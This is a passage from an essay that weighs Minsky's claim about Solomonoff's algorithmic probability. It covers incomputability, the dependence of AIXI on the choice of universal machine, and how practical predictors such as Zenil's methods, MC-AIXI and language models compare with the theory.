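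The best defence of Minsky's remark is that he was talking about prediction. Turing's machine is not a method of prediction, and Shannon's theory assumes the probabilities are already known. There is a strong case that Solomonoff found the most general method of prediction, but "the most important discovery since Gödel" is a much broader claim.

### A method that nobody can run

Minsky himself raised the objection that algorithmic probability is incomputable, but Solomonoff did not think it was a valid objection. Solomonoff called a method complete if it is guaranteed to find any describable regularity in the data from a fairly small sample. Algorithmic probability was the only complete method he knew of, and any computable method will miss some patterns.

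The philosopher Hilary Putnam had reached the opposite conclusion in 1963, in an attack on Carnap, Solomonoff's old teacher. Putnam wanted a universal method that would eventually detect every computable pattern and that a computer could run. He used the opposite-bit trick described earlier to show that no method can meet both conditions, and he judged the search for a universal method futile. Solomonoff dropped the second condition and accepted a method that no computer can run.

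This works as a defence of the definition, but less well if the theory is supposed to help anybody predict. Sterkenburg raises two objections. First, if computability no longer matters, a plain weighted average of all computable sources would do, since it also converges on the right predictions and its probabilities add up to one without normalization. Second, the usual reason to prefer M is that a computer can at least approximate it from below, but this does not hold for M's predictions.

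Sterkenburg then considers how someone would use an approximation that keeps changing. At some point they must stop the computer and make a forecast. If a computable rule determines when they stop, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. If no such rule exists, the method could never be carried out. I can't see a way round this for anyone who wants a method that is both usable and universal, though it doesn't rule out a usable method that is good but not universal.

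Even M excludes some hypotheses. *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, another forum essay, describes an alien who claims to own a device more powerful than anything the prior covers, even after the prior has been widened beyond ordinary computers. The prior gives this claim a probability of exactly zero, which no evidence can raise. Most people would want to give the claim a small chance. An advocate can correctly reply that, by the penalty bound above, M still predicts the device's output at least about as well as any computer program could, but the alien's claim would still have zero probability.

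### A different machine

The earlier toy example had three programs that fit the data 0101. Suppose somebody builds a universal machine on which "0101, then all 1s" takes 2 bits instead of 9, and the other two programs keep their lengths.

| Program | Weight on the old machine | Weight on the new machine |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat 01 | 16/512 | 16/512 |
| 0101, then all 1s | 1/512 | 128/512 |
| 0101, then all 0s | 1/512 | 1/512 |
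| **Probability that the next bit is 0** | **17/18 (94%)** | **17/145 (12%)** |

The data and the theory are the same, and the forecast has reversed.

The two machines agree after one more bit. If it is a 0, it rules out the program that the new machine weights more heavily, and both machines give a probability of 16/17 that the next bit is a 1. If it is a 1, only "0101, then all 1s" remains on either machine. The invariance theorem gives a weaker guarantee for any two universal machines. The extra weight that one machine gives a program is a fixed factor, and enough data from a computable source will overcome it.

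Sterkenburg points out that the theorem helps if one chooses the two machines first and then collects more and more data. But if the data come first, one can choose a machine that gives them almost any complexity. People who want to predict what comes next from limited data are in the second position. They need a reason to prefer the original machine to one chosen after the data, and the theory does not supply it.

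### How a bad machine can ruin AIXI

The choice of machine is a much more serious problem for AIXI. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that no invariance theorem can hold for AIXI.

Leike and Hutter's main construction is the dogmatic prior, which can be built around any policy that a computer can follow, where a policy is a rule that fixes an action for every possible history. The dogmatic prior is a universal prior that gives a very high weight to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent obeys the policy. After the first disobedience, the environment gives a reward of zero forever, which Leike and Hutter call going to hell.

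While the agent obeys, the threatening environment and the normal one make identical predictions, so no observation can change their relative weights. Only disobeying would test whether the threat is real, and AIXI doesn't disobey because the expected loss is far too high. With rewards between 0 and 1, it will obey for as long as it expects the policy to earn more than some small amount ε. A predictor never has this problem, because the next bit arrives whatever it forecasts, and a wrong forecast reduces the weight of the bad hypothesis.

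Such machines are hard to exclude as freakish because they need not be very different from ordinary ones. If ε is 1/1000, programs for the ordinary machine need only about 10 extra bits to run on the dogmatic one. Those 10 bits would raise the upper bound on total squared error in Solomonoff induction by about 3.5, but in AIXI they can keep the agent following the prescribed policy for life. Leike and Hutter give the example of a policy that predicts every third bit correctly and gets the others wrong. An AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior would follow that policy and do worse than random guessing.

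The proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal is correct, but Leike and Hutter also showed that every policy is Pareto optimal, including doing nothing. For each policy, some computable environment gives it high reward and its rivals low reward. On a suitably chosen machine, doing nothing also scores very close to the maximum on the intelligence measure that Legg and Hutter had proposed. Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is a "relative theory" that depends on the choice of machine, though they allowed that it might still serve as a gold standard.

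One partial remedy is to make the agent explore more. Tor Lattimore designed an agent called BayesExp in 2013 that explores more than AIXI does, and its average performance approaches the best possible whichever machine one picks. But it has to try actions that, by its own estimates, are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. The other remedy is to find a natural machine. Markus Müller tried this in 2010 by letting universal machines simulate one another at random, with shorter translations more likely, and asking which machines would turn up most often in the long run. He found that no stable answer exists.

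This weakens the use of Minsky's remark to promote AIXI more than the remark itself. In his surviving words, he praised a theory of how to make predictions and did not mention AIXI or agents.

### What there is to approximate

Sterkenburg's remaining criticisms bear directly on Minsky's call to work on approximations. Advocates often say that the theory explains why simple hypotheses deserve preference. Sterkenburg replies that M succeeds because it gives every computable source some weight, and that one can define the same family of priors without starting from coin tosses and short programs. An advocate could answer that weights adding up to one must eventually shrink along any infinite list, so most complicated hypotheses must get very little weight. That is correct, but it does not determine which hypotheses should come early in the list.

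Treating M as a gold standard has a similar weakness. Any predictor that a computer can run counts as an approximation to M under some choice of universal machine and limit on computing time, so the advice to approximate M rules out none of them. Sterkenburg thinks this leaves only the advice to include as many hypotheses as possible, and he asks, "did we need all this math for that?"

He also reports a dilemma that the philosopher Sven Neth set out in 2023. When critics complain that M depends on the machine, advocates answer that different versions converge. When critics complain that nobody can calculate M, advocates answer that computers can approximate it. Neth argues that they can't give both answers, because two computable approximations need not converge. Each must give probability zero to some computable sequence, and the sequences may differ. For example, if one predictor always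 gives the next bit a 50% chance of being 0 and another always gives it a 100% chance, their predictions will never converge, even after a million 0s.

Neth's dilemma is a serious problem for anyone who claims that the theory gives usable objective probabilities. Minsky wanted only approximations that predict better than the methods of 2010, and these need not be universal or agree with their rivals in the limit. Sterkenburg's point about approximations is a bigger problem for Minsky's forecast. If every successful predictor counts as an approximation to M, the forecast could never fail, so a fair test has to count only methods that people derived from the theory.

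## Whether practical approximations have outpredicted other methods

Minsky forecast that practical approximations to algorithmic probability would give better predictions than anything available in June 2010. Practical predictors have improved greatly since then, but it is hard to tell whether algorithmic probability contributed to the improvement.

A method supports the forecast if it runs on a real computer, beats the methods of 2010 on data that nobody chose to suit it, and succeeds because of the theory. Resemblance to M does little to show that a method meets the last condition because, as Sterkenburg pointed out, any computable predictor counts as an approximation to M on some choice of machine.

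### Counting the outputs of small machines

Zenil, whom Chaitin singled out for doing what Minsky advised, took the most literal approach. His Coding Theorem Method runs a very large number of small Turing machines and counts how often they output each string. If one output in every 1,000 is 0101, the method gives 0101 an algorithmic probability of about 1/1000. It then uses Levin's coding theorem to estimate the string's Kolmogorov complexity as −log₂(1/1000), or about 10 bits.

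This works only for short strings. For longer data, the Block Decomposition Method cuts the data into short blocks, looks up the estimate for each block and adds the estimates. A block that occurs n times counts once, plus log₂ n bits for the repetition, so eight copies of a block with an estimate of 10 bits add 13 bits to the total rather than 80. The method can miss patterns that run across the cuts. In the worst case, its estimates approach Shannon's entropy, the statistical measure that Zenil wanted to improve on.

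*A Review of Methods for Estimating Algorithmic Complexity* (Zenil, 2020) defended this approach in reply to a short review by Vitányi. Vitányi and his colleagues had been among the first to put Kolmogorov complexity to practical use, by using ordinary compression programs to approximate it. Zenil credited them with this, but argued that the popular compressors only find repetition. They can't shorten the digits of π, for example, though a short program prints them. Zenil and Vitányi also disagreed about the choice of machine. Vitányi had described a machine for which the invariance theorem fails, but Zenil called such machines artificial and said nobody knew whether any natural machine had the same defect.

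Zenil is right about the popular compressors, but his own method relies on the coding theorem, which holds only to within a constant. For a string of a dozen bits, that constant could easily be larger than the complexity itself. His best answer is that different kinds of small machine give similar values in practice. He also reported that algorithmic probability accounts for up to 60% of the tendency of random programs to print simple strings, even on machines too weak to be universal.

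All of this concerns how to measure complexity, whereas Minsky's forecast was about prediction. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) included a small prediction test in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*. They listed 11,250 simple rules for generating bits and picked 48 of them as targets. Each method saw the first 16 bits of a target's output and had to predict the next 64. Several methods could search the list for rules that matched those 16 bits, and differed only in how they weighted the matching rules.

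| Method | Bits predicted correctly | Log loss (lower is better) | Continuations exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules that fit, equally weighted | 74.8% | 0.70 | 16.7% |
| Rules weighted by another complexity estimate | 71.7% | 3.19 | 37.5% |
| Rules weighted by program length | 65.4% | 1.81 | 10.4% |
| Rules weighted by Block Decomposition | 64.3% | 6.00 | 27.1% |
| Small neural network | 54.4% | 6.89 | 0% |
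| Context tree weighting (1995) | 53.8% | 0.81 | 2.1% |

Block Decomposition predicted more bits correctly than context tree weighting, which predicts each bit from the bits just before it and was one of the best general predictors available in 2010. This is only weak support for Minsky's remark, because Block Decomposition had a list that contained the correct answer and context tree weighting did not. Block Decomposition also had a far worse log loss, which is the average of the −log₂ penalties described earlier and rises most with confident mistakes. A bigger problem for the theory is that giving every rule the same weight worked better than any preference for simple rules, on both accuracy and log loss. This may be because the researchers took equal numbers of targets from four families of rules, instead of drawing simple rules more often.

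### An approximation of AIXI

AIXI needs two impossible calculations, an average over all programs and a search through every possible future. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) replaced the first with a version of context tree weighting, which averages over many rules for how much of the recent past matters and gives simpler rules more weight. It replaced the full search with an agent that simulated between 250 and 25,000 possible futures before each move and spent most of its effort on the promising ones.

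The researchers tested the agent on nine small games and puzzles without telling it the rules. In one, a tiger is behind one door and gold is behind the other. Opening the door with the gold earns 10 points, and opening the other loses 100. Listening loses 1 point and gives the tiger's position correctly 85% of the time. The agent learned to listen first, and averaged 1.12 points per turn. In a simplified form of poker it averaged 0.06 points per round, which matches the best possible average (1/18) after rounding. It did at least as well as two other learning programs wherever the researchers compared them. In a version of Pac-Man where it could see only its immediate surroundings, it learned to find food and run away from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill.

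These were good results for a general method, but the games were tiny, and the agent needed 500,000 turns to learn to play noughts and crosses almost perfectly against an opponent who moved at random. Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or audio. Their paper first appeared nine months before the panel, so their agent was one of the methods that Minsky's approximations would have to beat.

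### Networks trained on random programs

In *Learning Universal Predictors*, the work closest to what Minsky asked for, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind trained neural networks to imitate M. (They quote Minsky's praise in a footnote.) M describes what a universal machine prints when it runs random programs, so a network that learned to predict such outputs perfectly would make the same predictions as M without having to search through programs.

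Grau-Moya and colleagues wrote their random programs in a language with seven instructions and stopped each program after 1,000 steps or 256 symbols of output. They trained five kinds of network in three sizes, using 500,000 batches of 128 sequences. Larger networks predicted better. All the networks beat a benchmark that used the program behind each sequence, even though they were not given those programs. The researchers acknowledge that the benchmark is loose.

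In a separate experiment, they trained networks on sources for which context tree weighting is the best possible predictor. The largest of the Transformers, the type of network used in language models, predicted equally well. The networks trained on random programs did slightly better than random guessing on 15 unfamiliar tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. However, the Transformers failed on sequences four times as long as those they had trained on.

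This shows that a network can learn to average over many hypotheses, as the theory requires. It doesn't fulfil the forecast, because the network only matched context tree weighting, a method from 1995, and all the data were artificial. No method could have beaten context tree weighting in that experiment.

### Language models as compressors

Any predictor can also compress data. A technique called arithmetic coding uses the predictor's probabilities to give likely data short codes and unlikely data long ones. The code's length is almost exactly the sum of the −log₂ penalties, so a model that compresses better also predicts better.

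*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) used this to compare Chinchilla 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), with compressors that existed by 2010. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original.

| Compressor | Wikipedia text | Pieces of images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 |
| LZMA2 | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 |
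| Specialised (PNG for images, FLAC for audio) | – | 58.5 | 30.3 |
| Small Transformer trained on Wikipedia | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| Chinchilla 70B | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |

(The paper's abstract gives even lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech.)

Chinchilla beat every older compressor, even on images and sound, though it was trained mainly on text. The small Transformer more than doubled the size of the images and speech, so the larger model's generality is impressive. Chinchilla's result on text is less impressive because its training data included Wikipedia, so it may have already seen the articles it compressed.

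These figures also leave out the model, which is 140 times the size of the data. With the model included, the compressed Wikipedia text is about 14,000% of its original size. This matters if one takes the theory literally, since Solomonoff's prior gives such a long program almost no weight, but much less if one already has the model and only wants good predictions.

The Hutter Prize avoids both problems. Entrants must compress a gigabyte of Wikipedia within limits on computing, and the size of their program counts toward the compressed total. Hutter based the prize on Solomonoff induction, so it's the nearest thing to a public contest on Minsky's forecast. The winning technique, however, came from machine learning. According to *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (2026), the top entry is a variant of CMIX, which predicts each bit with an ensemble of neural networks.

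The result for sound has held up less well. In *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (2026), FLAC beat language models on nearly every kind of recording. FLAC shrank one set of bird recordings about sixfold, while the language model shrank it about fourfold.

### Whether language models approximate Solomonoff induction

*Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (Wan and Mei, 2025) presents this claim as a theorem. A trained model and the arithmetic code for a text x together form a program that prints x. M(x) includes the weights of programs built this way, so their total weight can't exceed M(x). As training improves the model's predictions, the codes get shorter and the programs' total weight rises toward M(x).

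This argument proves very little, because it would also show that gzip approximates M and that any better compressor approximates it more closely. It sets no limit on how far the model remains from M. Wan and Mei also build the trained model into the universal machine, so that the model's length doesn't count. For Chinchilla, that would mean a machine with more than a trillion bits of built-in knowledge. Zenil and colleagues point out that, in a later version, Wan and Mei explicitly state their assumption that their substitute prior is already close to Solomonoff's, which is the point in dispute.

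The work on random programs contains a better argument. A network that learns to predict data from many sources averages over those sources, giving more weight to the ones that were common in training and that fit the data so far. Language models learn from extremely varied text, so Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest that the models' skill at picking up new tasks from a few examples could be a sign of "a rough approximation of Solomonoff induction".

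But the weights in a language model come largely from what people write, not from the lengths of programs. Language models resemble Solomonoff's theory least in the prior, which was his own contribution to Bayesian statistics.

Advocates can reply that neural networks are also biased towards simplicity. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) supports this with a proof that, in the limit, penalising large weights in a network compresses data as well as choosing the hypothesis with the shortest total description. The proof assumes that training finds the best possible network and that task complexity grows without limit, so it is only suggestive about real models.

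Even a model that came very close to M might not inherit its guarantees. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, considered a predictor whose expected log loss is worse than the ideal by a small amount η. Averaged over all sources, with simple ones counting more, its extra squared error is at most a fixed multiple of η. For a single source μ, however, the extra error can be as large as roughly

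η × 2^K(μ)

where K(μ) is again the length of the shortest program for the source. If η is 0.001 and the source takes 30 bits to describe, this is about a million, ignoring constant factors. The exact theory's ceiling for the same source is about 10.

Suppose a model predicts badly only after an opening that has one chance in a billion. This hardly affects its average score, but the model will predict badly every time on a source that always begins that way. Li and Teng think this helps to explain why models do well on benchmarks and badly in unusual situations.

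Zenil and colleagues tested 26 language models with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters and concluded that they do not estimate Solomonoff induction. They compared the models' predictions of sequences made up of three different digits with those of the Krichevsky–Trofimov code, a simple formula based on how often each digit has appeared. A weighted average that gives this formula a weight of 10% can never trail it by more than log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. After 24 digits, every model trailed by more than that on its worst sequence. The best model was 4.5 bits behind, the median 36.5 and the worst 128.

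M itself might fail this test. If the shortest program for the formula is 50 bits long, M could fall as much as 50 bits behind the formula, further than the median model did. The results over 256 digits are more informative. Three models settled at roughly 7 to 13 bits behind, as a weighted average would, but three others kept falling further behind. Those three are evidence against the claim, though the test discarded any probability a model gave to anything other than the three digits, which was up to 83% for one model. Zenil also has a stake in the outcome, because the paper recommends his methods as an alternative.

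### Why a powerful predictor has to be complex

Four years before the panel, Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* proved a limit on what any computable approximation can achieve, even with unlimited time, memory and data. Any computable predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least about n, where learning a sequence means eventually making no more mistakes in predicting it.

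The proof uses the opposite-bit trick described earlier. The program that generates a sequence the predictor fails on is only slightly longer than the predictor. So every simple predictor fails on some simple sequence, and a predictor that can learn every sequence up to a high complexity can't be simple.

Legg then adapted Chaitin's version of Gödel's theorem to show that, in any consistent set of axioms, once n passes some limit, no particular predictor can be proved to learn all sequences of complexity up to n. He estimated this limit at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of axioms and machine. Predictors beyond the limit exist, but nobody could prove that a given predictor is one of them. Legg concluded that developing very general predictors would have to become mainly experimental.

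Language models have billions of parameters and engineers found them by experiment, but this doesn't confirm Legg's result that some sequences can be predicted only by complex predictors, because those sequences take an extremely long time to compute. Legg also showed that one short program can learn every sequence whose nth bit takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute, which includes almost any sequence a forecaster will meet. However, this program tries all programs of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each, so by the hundredth bit it would need more than 10⁶⁰ steps. The main obstacle to practical forecasting is therefore computing time, which algorithmic probability ignores.

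### Fulfilled, or only described afterwards

The case that Minsky was right rests on the results of language models, which predict text far better than the compressors of 2010 and do so by minimising the same penalty that M keeps low for every computable source. They also handle many kinds of data with one method, as an approximation to M should. Minsky didn't say how people would find the approximations, so an advocate can argue that it doesn't matter whether the engineers were thinking of Solomonoff.

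The counterargument is that Solomonoff's theory contributed little to language models. Log loss and arithmetic coding belong to Shannon's branch of information theory. The models otherwise depended on gradient descent (adjusting a network's parameters in small steps to reduce its errors), huge collections of text and more computing power. Engineers could have built them if Solomonoff had never published. Minsky complained in 2011 that statistical learning was a step back towards Pavlov, so he probably would not have expected it to provide the approximation he had asked for.

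The case against seems stronger, because methods derived from the theory have so far outpredicted others mainly on small or artificial problems, and the methods that predicted best on real data came from elsewhere. The theory did influence some of the people involved. Legg later co-founded DeepMind, and Hutter co-wrote both DeepMind papers, but those papers explain or imitate the success of neural networks more than they contributed to it.

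One experiment could show more clearly how much the theory contributes to better prediction. Grau-Moya and colleagues propose adding the output of random programs to the ordinary training data of large models, and Li and Teng's results give some reason to expect this to help with important sources that are rare in human text. If a model trained with the extra data predicted ordinary text better than an otherwise identical model trained for just as long, the improvement would come from Solomonoff's prior.
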